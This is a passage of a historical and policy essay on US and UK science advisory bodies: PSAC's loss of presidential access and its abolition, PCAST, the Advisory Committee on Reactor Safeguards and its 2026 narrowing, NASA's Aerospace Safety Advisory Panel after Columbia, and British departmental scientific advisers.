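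Killian gave another explanation in a March 1975 letter to Vice President Rockefeller. He recalled that PSAC's defence studies had been influential largely because the NSC was there to consider them seriously. Civilian policy had no similar body to take up the later reports on energy, food and the environment and follow them through.

### Losing the president's ear

Donald Hornig, a Princeton chemist, became science adviser in January 1964, shortly after Johnson succeeded Kennedy. Kennedy had chosen him, and Johnson let the appointment stand. Simmons thought the two men never understood each other. Hornig sent long, complicated memos, and the president's staff eventually had to attach short notes explaining them. He also annoyed Johnson by defending research budgets against wartime cuts, because Johnson thought the money helped draft dodgers hide in graduate schools.

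Kistiakowsky dates the breach later. In his account, Johnson at first welcomed the science adviser to high-level discussions, but then realised that PSAC, like most of the scientific community, had little enthusiasm for his escalation of the Vietnam War. In Johnson's last two years or so in office, the adviser and PSAC had almost no access to him, and other officials soon knew it. Kistiakowsky describes an unwritten rule that White House staff who lose access to the president also lose influence elsewhere in government, even on matters that would never have reached the president.

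Hornig could still get small projects through, usually ones that cost nothing, with help from other aides such as Joseph Califano. Simmons gives the example of a consulting organisation set up for Pakistan or Korea.

The committee did not regain its access under Nixon, who took office in 1969 and appointed Lee DuBridge, another veteran of wartime radar. Simmons says that the two had a fairly close personal relationship, but that DuBridge got into trouble by using it to go around the budget office and other centres of power on the staff. In one early embarrassment, Nixon followed DuBridge's recommendation and offered Franklin Long the directorship of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Nixon withdrew the offer when his political staff objected, then made it again, but Long refused.

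DuBridge later said that the staff had built "an impenetrable wall around the President", according to HuffPost's *When A President Banishes Science From The White House*. Kistiakowsky recalls that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, insisted on filtering all information for the president about national security technology, and later assembled his own technical consultants.

Edward David, who replaced DuBridge in 1970, came from Bell Telephone Laboratories and was little known to the public. Kistiakowsky thought this made it easier to give him a low rank. David had to deal with the staff of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whereas earlier advisers had worked with its director as equals. In 1971 the White House began a search for new civilian technologies under William Magruder, who had run the government's supersonic airliner project. OST worked hard to supply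 ideas for the search. Departments and outside groups proposed more than a billion dollars of spending, which OMB cut to about $20 million for 1973.

### Arguing with the president in public

The Vietnam War had already divided the scientists from Johnson. Kistiakowsky, by then out of office, stopped advising the Defense Department after many years because of the war. Under Nixon, the dispute extended to two technical projects on which scientists could claim special authority.

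In early 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system of missiles for shooting down incoming nuclear warheads. He let it be known that he relied on the Defense Department, not PSAC or DuBridge, for technical judgements about it. Congress approved the funding, although former science advisers, PSAC members and consultants had gone there to criticise the plan. Stever quotes a senator who could not find any former presidential science adviser who favoured deploying the system.

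A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) rejected the supersonic airliner (SST) on environmental and economic grounds while Nixon was pushing hard for it. The Senate stopped the project in a close vote in 1971. Simmons thought that PSAC's role in this fight did the most damage to the science advisers' position.

Although Kistiakowsky opposed both projects, he had some sympathy with the president's complaint. One or two serving members had publicly opposed decisions that PSAC had discussed in confidence. He found it hard to see how someone could give a president confidential advice, using privileged information, and also campaign against the policy the president chose. A president who expects his advisers to campaign against his policies has good reason to tell them less. But members who are never allowed to speak out can lend their standing to a policy they have privately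 condemned.

In the autumn of 1972, after Nixon's re-election, PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with him. Stever arrived late and met the members coming out. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him. On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced a plan that abolished the Office of Science and Technology and moved its defence work to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, and the rest to the National Science Foundation. Congress had 60 days to react and did nothing. The plan also abolished the Space Council, one of PSAC's old competitors, so overlapping with PSAC's work did not protect it.

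Stever, the director of NSF, also became science adviser in July 1973. The White House said that he would have direct access to the president and would work on classified security questions. But in written answers to Congress in August 1974, Killian said that the NSF director reported to the Secretary of the Treasury in his advisory role and did not deal with defence at all. That same month Clay Whitehead (1974), an aide to President Ford, wrote a memo proposing a list of scientists for Ford to meet. He wanted the list to reach beyond the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment". Nixon's staff and some of Ford's had come to see PSAC's members as one more interest group.

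### Which explanation fits the dates?

The committee's loss of influence on security best fits the crowding-out explanation. It began under Kennedy, when the science adviser was close to the president and the public fights over missile defence and the SST were still years away. It also followed the growth of rival staffs at the Pentagon and the NSC. Skolnikoff and Brooks independently describe national security assistants from 1961 on as uncomfortable with PSAC's role. Stever gives a similar account, but he quotes a passage that also appears in Simmons's memo, so the two should not count as independent sources. Most of the other testimony comes from people who had served on or with the committee and so had an interest in blaming the surrounding offices.

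Competition from other offices explains much less of PSAC's decline under Johnson. The offices that had weakened PSAC already existed when he took office, and by Kistiakowsky's account he still welcomed its chairman then. The chairman lost access after the disagreement over Vietnam. If Simmons is right that Hornig never had any access, a poor match between president and adviser would explain more than the war does. A new office is not the cause in either account.

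Johnson's presidency also makes it harder to use harmless advice to tell whether PSAC lost influence because other offices crowded it out or because the president disliked it. PSAC's reports on food and energy were fairly harmless to Johnson but had little effect, which would ordinarily point to crowding-out. But if Kistiakowsky's rule about lost access is right, when a president dislikes an adviser over one subject, the adviser's views on everything else can become worthless to other officials. The reports' failure would then have had nothing to do with their content or the number of competing offices.

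Under Nixon, the causes are hard to separate. The change of president in 1969 did not restore PSAC's access, which suggests that the surrounding offices mattered. But the dispute over missile defence began within months and gave Nixon his own reason to prefer other advisers. He could turn to them because the Pentagon and Kissinger's consultants could provide technical judgements without PSAC. Magruder's programme came after the disputes, so it seems more a sign of the committee's decline than its cause. The political explanation fits the abolition best, because PSAC had survived for about a decade after losing influence on security, and Nixon ended it after its members had publicly opposed him.

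Writers on the period weigh these causes differently. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, links the abolition to scientists' public opposition to the SST and missile defence. Stever calls it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. He also points to years of accumulated animosity and to new White House bodies that diluted the science office's influence. *In Sputnik's Shadow*, Wang's history of the committee, organises its last decade around Vietnam, missile defence and dissent under Nixon. This fits his view that the committee was valuable because of its scepticism about technology.

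Pielke and Klein emphasise a slower change, the growth in the number of scientific advisers. About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, many of them friends or friends of friends. By 2003 about 8,000 served on some 400 committees. Presidents no longer needed a single eminent person who could speak about all of science, because departments had specialists and formal procedures for consulting them. This probably explains why nobody has rebuilt the Eisenhower arrangement, but figures from 1950 and 2003 cannot show why access collapsed in the late 1960s. Skolnikoff and Brooks put more weight on the president's choice, arguing that no law can create a close adviser and that a White House body with political power independent of the president would probably end up ignored or destroyed.

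### PCAST, the successor

Congress gave the president a new science office in 1976, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In 1990 the first President Bush created PCAST, which resembles the old committee more than OSTP does. Evans and Matthews traced its history to 2023 using archives, published records and 19 oral history interviews with former members. The interviews are good evidence of how members saw their work, but weaker evidence of what presidents did because of it.

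PCAST has had much less money than PSAC. Its annual budget before 2012 ranged from $200,000 to $1.4 million and averaged about $600,000. PSAC's was more than $10 million, adjusted for inflation, a figure Evans and Matthews take from a 1974 essay by David Beckler, who had worked at OST. Under the first President Bush, the budget director reportedly made the science adviser tell a senator that PCAST's money would have to come out of one of the president's own space initiatives. OSTP's chief of staff, who told the story in a letter, thought the purpose was to embarrass him.

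Under President Obama, Congress cut OSTP's 2012 budget by a third because the office had held talks with Chinese officials. The Department of Energy took over PCAST's costs, which unexpectedly let Obama fund the council at levels consistently above the average of other administrations.

Presidents have varied widely in how much attention they gave it.

| President | Contact with PCAST | Output |
|---|---|---|
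| George H. W. Bush | Held the first meeting at Camp David; met it periodically | 7 reports |
| Clinton | Did not attend until its third meeting; rarely afterwards | 23 publications, including 14 letters |
| George W. Bush | Semi-regular by some accounts; outside critics thought PCAST inactive | 18 reports |
| Obama | Often attended its bimonthly meetings | 36 letters or reports |
| Trump, first term | Never met it | 3 reports |
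| Biden, to 2023 | Met it once or twice a year | First report dealt with the CHIPS and Science Act |

The entry for Clinton is uncertain. Sternberg (1996), in *President's Advisory Committee Straddles Worlds Of Politics, Science*, reported that PCAST had met with him only once by March 1996. Evans and Matthews also say that he rarely met with it, but elsewhere they describe his attendance as comparable to Biden's. They suggest that he had left much of science policy to Vice President Gore, and a council that loses the president's attention in this way can still reach the person who handles its subject.

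Obama's PCAST produced 440 recommendations over eight years, and Evans and Matthews think his involvement encouraged members to work hard. He also gave the council more money, so it is difficult to tell how much his involvement contributed. The number of recommendations is also a poor measure of influence. Evans and Matthews say that a 2009 report on pandemic flu led to a directorate for global health security at the NSC, but the directorate dates from 2015, and other events in those six years could have prompted it. If the report did lead to it, PCAST, like PSAC, helped create a specialist office in its own field.

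Merging advisory committees can also fail to strengthen the one that remains. In 2005 the second President Bush merged PCAST with PITAC, a separate presidential committee on information technology. The government raised PCAST's maximum size to 45, and Bush added 14 members from computing and related fields the next year. Only one of them had served on PITAC, so PCAST took on that committee's duties with little of its experience. PCAST's membership reached 35, and its two chairmen later wrote that this was too many to manage and that about a quarter of the members had become inactive. The merger also required PCAST to report regularly to Congress on federal computing research, in addition to its regular report on nanotechnology. Evans and Matthews recommend meeting these obligations with short letters so that they take less time from other work.

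PCAST has mostly avoided the kind of conflict that ended PSAC. Its reports have usually covered university research, manufacturing, education and competitiveness, although it has also advised on security. Under the second President Bush, its chairmen said that close ties with the administration had kept its topics useful to officials. Between 1990 and the end of Trump's first term, only 12 members left early, most of them to take senior government jobs or join other high-level committees. These habits probably make a council easier for presidents to keep, but they may also make it less likely to tell a president that a project he cares about will fail.

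### Advice and coordination under one person

PCAST has worked alongside a coordinating body from the start. The 1976 law that created OSTP also created the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering and Technology (FCCSET), a group of agency representatives meant to plan programmes together and avoid duplication. President Carter lowered FCCSET's rank and moved it out of OSTP in 1980, and it stayed that way under President Reagan.

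The first President Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, revived FCCSET by appointing cabinet secretaries and agency heads to it. He also connected it to PCAST by assigning two or three PCAST members to review its reports in each of five fields, including climate and high-performance computing. Some of Bush's staff disliked the arrangement. His chief of staff, John Sununu, objected that FCCSET's new role raised serious questions about how the White House made policy, and that its basis in law might give Congress a way to intervene in that process.

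President Clinton replaced FCCSET in 1993 with the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and made himself its chairman. A government review had criticized FCCSET for being unable to make agencies take part in its projects or tell them how to spend their money. Clinton also formally assigned PCAST to advise the new council. In practice, presidents have rarely taken part in the NSTC, and the science adviser has run it.

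The link between PCAST and the NSTC has worked at least once. Late in Clinton's presidency, an NSTC working group drafted a national programme for nanotechnology, and the science adviser, Neal Lane, asked PCAST to review it. PCAST supported the plan and recommended spending some of the money on nanotechnology's social and ethical effects. The agencies supplied the detail, and outsiders could judge the proposal before the government adopted it. This arrangement came close to giving PCAST the kind of receiving body that Killian thought PSAC had lacked in civilian policy.

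The science adviser leads both councils, so each depends heavily on one person. This can reduce rivalry between them, but it also leaves PCAST vulnerable when the post is empty. Trump's first term was more than two years old when the Senate confirmed a science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, and Trump had appointed no PCAST members by then.

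## What did legal protection do for the reactor and spaceflight safety panels?

PSAC depended on presidential support and ended when one president withdrew it. Congress made two other US safety panels more secure by writing them into law. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has advised on the dangers of nuclear reactors under a statute since 1957, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has advised NASA since the late 1960s. Both still operate in 2026. But their statutes guarantee different things, and neither panel can stop a project.

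### The Fermi letter

The reactor committee is older than its statute. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up the first version in 1947 to examine the government's own reactors. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the AEC's successor, gives the committee's early formula for the size of the empty zone around a reactor. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed one mile, and a large power station needed about seventeen. Utilities wanted to build near the cities they served to save on transmission lines, so a cautious committee could cost them a lot of money.

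In 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison planned to build a reactor named after the physicist Enrico Fermi at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, a type that makes new fuel as it runs, and a huge step up from the AEC's small experimental breeder, which had partly melted the previous November. The nuclear reaction in the experimental reactor had tended to speed up as the fuel got hotter, and nobody had fully explained why.

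The committee met the company on 3 June and sent the AEC its letter three days later. It wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the plant could run at the site without danger to the public, though it had seen no facts showing that the reactor was unsafe there. It could not say whether research would provide that information before the planned opening in 1959 or 1960. The committee asked the AEC to expand its own breeder research. If tests could not show that the building would contain an accident, it wanted the AEC to turn a planned government reactor into a true prototype.

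The members agreed unanimously on the letter but differed on the odds. Harvey Brooks, a physicist who chaired the committee's group on fast reactors and later served on PSAC, put his own confidence at about 95% and that of some colleagues as low as 50%. He thought the committee should take the most cautious position and let the AEC decide what chance of an accident to accept, as long as it was "fully aware of what the risks are".

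By then the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had other reasons to approve the plant. More than a month before the committee met, the company had picked 8 August for the groundbreaking. On 28 June a House subcommittee accused Strauss of letting the country fall behind in nuclear power. He replied that the company would break ground in August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue the permit.

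Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee the next day while arguing for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about the letter. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray feared the AEC would ignore the danger and grant the permit anyway.

Anderson asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it and asked, perhaps as a condition, that he keep it "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. Michigan's governor also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused. Its officials had some serious arguments for secrecy. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, said his own reading of the letter had changed after he talked to the committee's members, so an outsider reading it alone could easily misunderstand it. He said staff and committee argued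 back and forth until both were satisfied. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried about what would happen when the AEC had to decide against the committee's advice.

On 1 August Murray asked the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether its views had changed, and McCullough said they had not. Murray voted against the permit and the other three commissioners present voted for it. Harold Vance conceded that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before the company had met reasonable safety requirements, but he thought the chances of solving the problems were good and that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August and released the committee's letter on 9 October.

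The AEC took some account of its advisers' concerns. On 11 July the company had amended its application to include many of the tests that the committee wanted. The AEC would expand its research, and the permit required the company to resolve the safety problems before it could operate the reactor. McCullough told his colleagues a week later that the AEC had not gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". The committee therefore seems to have changed the conditions but not the decision to start building, which matters because a plant is harder to refuse once it is half built.

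Brooks had warned that new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail". In October 1966, three years after the Fermi reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident supports Brooks's warning, but too little fuel melted to show whether the AEC's staff were right to trust the containment building.

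### Congress makes the committee permanent

Anderson's staff spent the winter of 1956–57 studying whether every reactor should have a public hearing, whether safety reports should be public, and whether the AEC should go on both promoting and regulating nuclear power. James Ramey, who directed the work, told AEC officials that the safeguards committee was "more powerful than any statutory committee". He thought that if this was true, Congress needed to know how the committee operated.

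The AEC resisted on all three points. Price thought committee members would write less candidly if the public could read their reports. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, later added that public reports would increase the workload of part-time members and leave them less time to develop safety standards. In December 1956 the AEC offered, as a compromise, to publish a staff memorandum about each proposed permit. This would have given the public the staff's reasons while keeping the committee's reports private.

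Anderson got his reforms passed by persuading his colleagues to attach them to an insurance bill that the AEC wanted. Reactor companies could not buy enough private insurance against a catastrophe, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large plant near Chicago unless the government covered the rest. The AEC disliked the reforms but backed the package, and President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

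Legal protection made the committee permanent and guaranteed it a role in licensing. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, it has at most fifteen members, whom the regulator appoints for four-year terms. Another section requires it to review every application for a permit to build a power or test reactor, or for a licence to operate one. This is mandatory referral, a rule that officials may not take certain decisions until an advisory body has reviewed them. The committee's report goes into the application's record, which the public can read unless secrecy rules prevent it. The AEC could therefore no longer bypass the committee or hide its advice.

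Congress considered going further by giving the advisory committee stop authority. Representative Chet Holifield, who called the insurance plan a subsidy to industry, proposed barring the AEC from issuing a licence if the committee's report was adverse. His amendment failed overwhelmingly.

The new arrangement was soon in use. On 5 November 1957, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported to Strauss on a 60-megawatt test reactor that NASA's predecessor wanted to build near Sandusky, Ohio, and cited the amended law as its reason for writing (*National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957).

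### A second opinion

In 1956 the AEC's licensing staff had no research capability. Mazuzan and Walker explain that Price depended for most of his technical information on the safeguards committee, the AEC's reactor developers and the companies applying for permits. The committee's power came partly from this lack of in-house expertise. When orders for nuclear plants boomed in the 1960s, the regulator needed many more engineers, and in 1975 a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety. Full-time staff now studied applications before they reached the committee, so its part-time members mostly provided a second opinion instead of knowledge the regulator lacked.

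In 1977 Congress also required the committee to review reactor safety research and report to it each year, so that legislators could hear the committee's views without waiting for a licence application. Congress removed this duty in 1998, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, so the law protected this access only as long as legislators remained interested in the reports.

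In March 1979, mechanical failures and a poor emergency response led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst commercial nuclear accident in US history. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) lists a separate enforcement office within the NRC among the reforms that followed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, wanted to strengthen the safeguards committee with more staff for independent analysis. It also wanted the committee to choose which applications to review, rather than having to review all of them, and to be able to raise any safety issue in licensing cases and demand a formal response.

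The committee got only part of that bargain. The statute still required it to review every application. The NRC's regulations eventually included a limited duty to reply. If the committee recommended a new safety rule, the Commission had to answer within 90 days. Because this right rested on a regulation, the NRC could later remove it without asking Congress.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reorganise and license reactors faster. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. Under the order, the committee's reviews of permits and licences should focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

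The NRC had to work out what counted as the minimum. Its *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page says the law requires the committee to review new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, and that the Commission may refer other work to it. The committee had nine members over the past year, though the law allows fifteen.

The NRC published a rule to carry out the order on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* describes its main provisions:

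| Subject | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the committee | At most 15 members, with no minimum | At least 7, still at most 15 |
| Renewals of operating licences | The NRC had to refer each one | No automatic referral |
| Changes to existing permits and licences | Regulations said the NRC might refer them | It drops the wording, but the Commission can still ask |
| Reactor safety research | The committee reviewed it every three years | No regular review |
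| Recommendations for new safety rules | A reply within 90 days | No right to recommend a rule and get a reply |

The rule also excludes emergency planning outside the plant, physical security and some related subjects from the committee's reviews, on the grounds that they have little to do with a reactor's own safety.

In June 2026 the eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* still required every licence renewal application to go to the committee. Many US plants are several decades old, so the committee regularly sees how reactors age. But this requirement was the NRC's own regulation, which the agency could delete, whereas only Congress could delete the statutory requirement to review new reactors.

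The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The agency chose this quick procedure because it considered the change uncontroversial. That is a little surprising, since *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported in July that a bill to scale down the committee had alarmed Democrats in Congress. The House has since passed a bill that would write the order's instruction into law, and it is now before the Senate. If it becomes law, a later president could not restore the committee's old role just by cancelling the order.

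Supporters of the change have a reasonable case, because the NRC's staff already examine each application and a committee that reviews every one again will often repeat their work. Kemeny's commission had also doubted that the committee needed to see every case. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the reform focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, called the rule "reflective of our mission". His support is some evidence in the rule's favor, although the Commission that wrote the rule also appoints the committee's members.

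Someone has to decide what is novel before anyone has looked closely. If the NRC decides, the agency under review chooses which cases its reviewer examines. A focus on novelty could also miss the unexpected problems caused by ordinary parts that Brooks had in mind. Kemeny's commission would have let the committee choose its own cases and given it a stronger right to an answer. The 2026 rule keeps the narrower workload but removes the right to an answer.

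Duplication is also more useful when the first check gets weaker. In March 2026 Nilsen reported on an internal NRC document that proposed cutting annual inspection hours at nuclear plants by 40%, although inspectors based at the plants would stay. Inspection is separate from licensing, and the executive order allows the staff who license new reactors to grow. But the NRC was planning to inspect running plants less in the same year that it moved to stop automatically referring licence renewals to the committee.

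The NRC estimates that the change saves less than $400,000 a year, so money is not much of a reason for it. Saving time matters more, because the order sets tight deadlines for licensing. The merits of the rule depend more on whether the committee's reviews had been delaying licences, and by how much, than on the money saved.

The reactor committee has still done better than many others. Riddle (2026), in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, reported in July that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees. The reactor committee stands to lose functions, but the order to shrink it had to keep those required by statute.

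### Many safety offices, one shuttle

The fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in January 1967 led Congress to create the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Its statute, which resembles the reactor committee's, requires the panel to review safety studies that NASA refers to it and to advise on hazards and the adequacy of safety standards. But while every reactor application must go to the reactor committee, NASA can launch a spacecraft without consulting the panel.

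On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I*, published that August, describes how NASA handled concerns about the foam during the flight. Engineers asked through several routes for the military to photograph the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and managers had come to think of it as a repair problem. NASA would normally have required proof that the shuttle was safe, but the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not do so without the pictures.

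NASA had a safety office at headquarters and others at its space centres, the shuttle programme had its own safety managers, and the contractors had safety staff. NASA told the investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble. The board concluded in its chapter on *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that this picture "did not reflect reality". Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to check. The board had expected them to be closely involved in the decisions about *Columbia*, but found them mostly silent.

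The board's explanation was largely about how safety work was organised and funded. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work on the shuttle, so safety staff relied on the managers they were supposed to check. They could do little detailed analysis of their own, and in a dispute the programme usually had more data and more engineers. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, the same official handled shuttle safety for both the centre and the programme, which made it hard to tell whom he was checking and whom he worked for. *Organizational Structure*, part of a NASA follow-up to the board's report, says the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

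The shuttle's safety offices depended on the programme's money and data and shared its belief that foam was a familiar nuisance, so they did not provide the redundancy that Landau had in mind. An extra office with the same dependence would have added little. The *Columbia* case is therefore weak evidence that having too many advisers kept any of them from being heard. The engineers did not get their concern acted on because they could not get evidence and had no one outside the programme with the power to demand it.

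The advisory panel was independent of the programme but too removed from its operations to help during *Columbia*'s last flight. The flight lasted 16 days, and the panel gave its views in periodic reports. No law required the managers to tell the panel about the foam, and its advice could not have reached them in time unless someone had consulted it. Before the flight, the panel could have influenced matters such as how NASA treated earlier foam strikes or paid its safety staff, but the investigators judged that its influence on these had been weak.

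The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before another shuttle flew. According to Warwick, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause was NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances". The board expected people within NASA to resist the changes.

### Resignation and repair

On 22 September 2003 all nine members of NASA's safety panel resigned, along with two consultants. Their chair, Shirley McCarty, told the agency's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that the resignations would free him and Congress to "revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission". NASA quoted her in its release *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003).

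The investigators and Congress had just criticized the panel for its lack of influence, according to FlightGlobal. The news summary *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reports that some members complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. Both complaints could be true, and together they show that outsiders may blame a panel for having too little influence even when the agency it advises was free to disregard it.

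The statute ensured that the panel would continue after the resignations. NASA named nine new members in November. None worked for NASA or one of its major contractors, and one, Steven Wallace, had sat on the *Columbia* board, according to *NASA reconstitutes safety panel* (2003). In 2005 Congress amended the law, and the panel now reports every year to Congress as well as to the administrator, so it no longer depends on the administrator to pass on unwelcome findings. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says it draws on quarterly public meetings and the members' own fact-finding.

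NASA's other reforms dealt more directly with what had gone wrong during the flight. The investigators had recommended an independent technical authority, meaning engineers outside a programme who control its technical requirements and decide whether managers may waive them. A shuttle manager under pressure to launch would then need the agreement of someone whose budget and career did not depend on the schedule. The investigators also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, where people with concerns could get tests and analysis from specialists outside the programme, which the engineers had needed in 2003.

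Better advice could not immediately make a fragile design safe. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations for returning to flight, according to BTW Media. When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, it shed another large piece of foam. This time NASA responded by pausing flights again and redesigning the tank.

In its latest report, which covers 2025 and came out on 25 February 2026, the panel warned that NASA's greatest problems were connected and involved its workforce, budget, contracts and technical authority. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. NASA is also buying more spaceflight as a service from companies that own the vehicles, which can make it unclear who is responsible for safety. An independent technical authority needs engineers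 who understand the spacecraft well enough to argue about it, and NASA may find them harder to keep with fewer staff and fewer spacecraft of its own.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the report, saying that independent assessments "will make NASA better" (New Space Economy, *NASA’s Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, also praised the panel (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*). Their praise is an encouraging sign that people at the top read the panel's work, or at least know about it, but it does not commit anyone to hire engineers or rewrite a contract.

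### What the statutes secured

The two panels have similar legal origins, but the reactor committee has a much stronger claim on individual decisions.

| | Reactor committee | NASA panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The Commission they advise | NASA's administrator |
| Must experts on the panel review a decision first? | Yes, for each permit or licence for a power or test reactor | No, not for a launch |
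| Who can read its advice | The public, apart from secret material | Congress, NASA and the public |
| Must the agency reply? | Only on proposed safety rules, until the 2026 rule removes this | The statute sets no deadline |
| Can it stop the activity? | No | No |

Each panel relies on the agency it advises for its members. The statute sets no minimum size for the reactor committee, so the NRC could let it shrink considerably without breaking that law. Congress can promise a panel a role in the process, but the agency still has a say in who serves on it and how much help they get.

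The guaranteed hearing is probably the most valuable thing either statute provides. Before 1957, a company could break ground while the AEC kept the safeguards committee's doubts secret. After that, the committee had to report before the AEC could issue a permit. This removed the two easiest ways to avoid unwelcome advice, which were keeping it secret and acting before it arrived. It does not prove that reactors became safer as a result, because the committee had already been reviewing major reactors, and the staff, designs and rules all changed over the same years.

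Such a rule suits reactors better than spaceflight. A company submits an application and the regulator studies it for months, so there is an obvious time to consult the committee. A shuttle flight required hundreds of small judgements within a few days, most of them harmless. Sending them all to a panel of outsiders would have been impractical, and sending only the important ones would have required managers to recognise that the foam was important. For such decisions, NASA's reforms put independent engineers close to the programme and gave them control over some of its requirements.

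Publishing the panels' advice worked best when someone with power used it. In 1956 a dissenting commissioner read aloud about three sentences of advice, which gave Anderson the material for a new law. He could push it through because the AEC badly wanted its insurance bill. The NASA panel could also speak publicly before *Columbia*, but it took the loss of the shuttle to get the agency to reorganise its safety work.

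## Do advisers placed inside departments weaken the central council?

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA placed independent engineers closer to the programmes whose decisions they checked. The United Kingdom does something similar across its government, with a Government Chief Scientific Adviser at the centre and a chief scientific adviser in most departments. A departmental adviser can hear of a plan while it is still a draft and tell the minister what scientists elsewhere think of it. But the minister may also rely on that adviser alone and not consult the centre. PSAC had helped to create a rival to itself, the Pentagon's research director, and a British department's adviser could displace the centre in the same way.

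### The centre and its network

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser ranks with the permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the prime minister's most senior official. The Government Office for Science (2023), which the adviser heads, describes the job as advising the prime minister and Cabinet and improving the use of scientific evidence in government. In an emergency the adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE is the nearest British equivalent to PSAC, but it meets only during emergencies.

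Harold Wilson appointed the first cross-government adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to the Institute for Government. Robert May, who held the post from 1995 to 2000, told the House of Lords that it had dwindled to about a day a week of visits to the prime minister's policy unit before John Major's government restored its rank in the 1990s (Hansard, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, 2012). He said that this rank and his direct access to two prime ministers let him keep much of Britain's defence research in the public sector when the Ministry of Defence wanted to spin out all of it.

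Lord Oxburgh said in Hansard's *Research* (2011) that until a couple of decades earlier, departments that needed research tended to run their own institutes. Departmental advisers seem to have partly filled the gap left by those institutes, and the centre wanted more of these advisers. In UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Science and Technology First Special Report*, from the 2006–07 session, the government welcomed MPs' praise for progress in "building a community" of them. By October 2012 there were 14 departmental advisers, along with more than 70 scientific advisory committees on subjects such as nutrition and drug use.

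The departmental advisers also form a network under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. According to the UK Government's *Chief Scientific Advisers*, its members advise ministers, advise the Government Chief Scientific Adviser on science policy, and work together on problems that cross departments. Each therefore serves a department while belonging to something like a central council.

### Who saw the minister?

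The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee investigated the departmental advisers in 2011 and 2012. The Ministry of Defence had decided to lower its adviser's rank, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport had dropped the post after the 2010 election.

The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group whose members include universities, companies and learned societies, told the committee that only three departments gave their adviser a seat on the management board and only five gave the adviser direct control of the research budget (CaSE, 2012). Four posts were vacant. Nine departments did not publish how many times their adviser had met the secretary of state or the responsible minister in the year to June 2011.

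In a scorecard of departments, CaSE (2011) gave numbers of meetings for four advisers.

| Department | Adviser's position | Meetings with ministers, June 2010 to June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| International Development | Professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 19, including 7 with the secretary of state |
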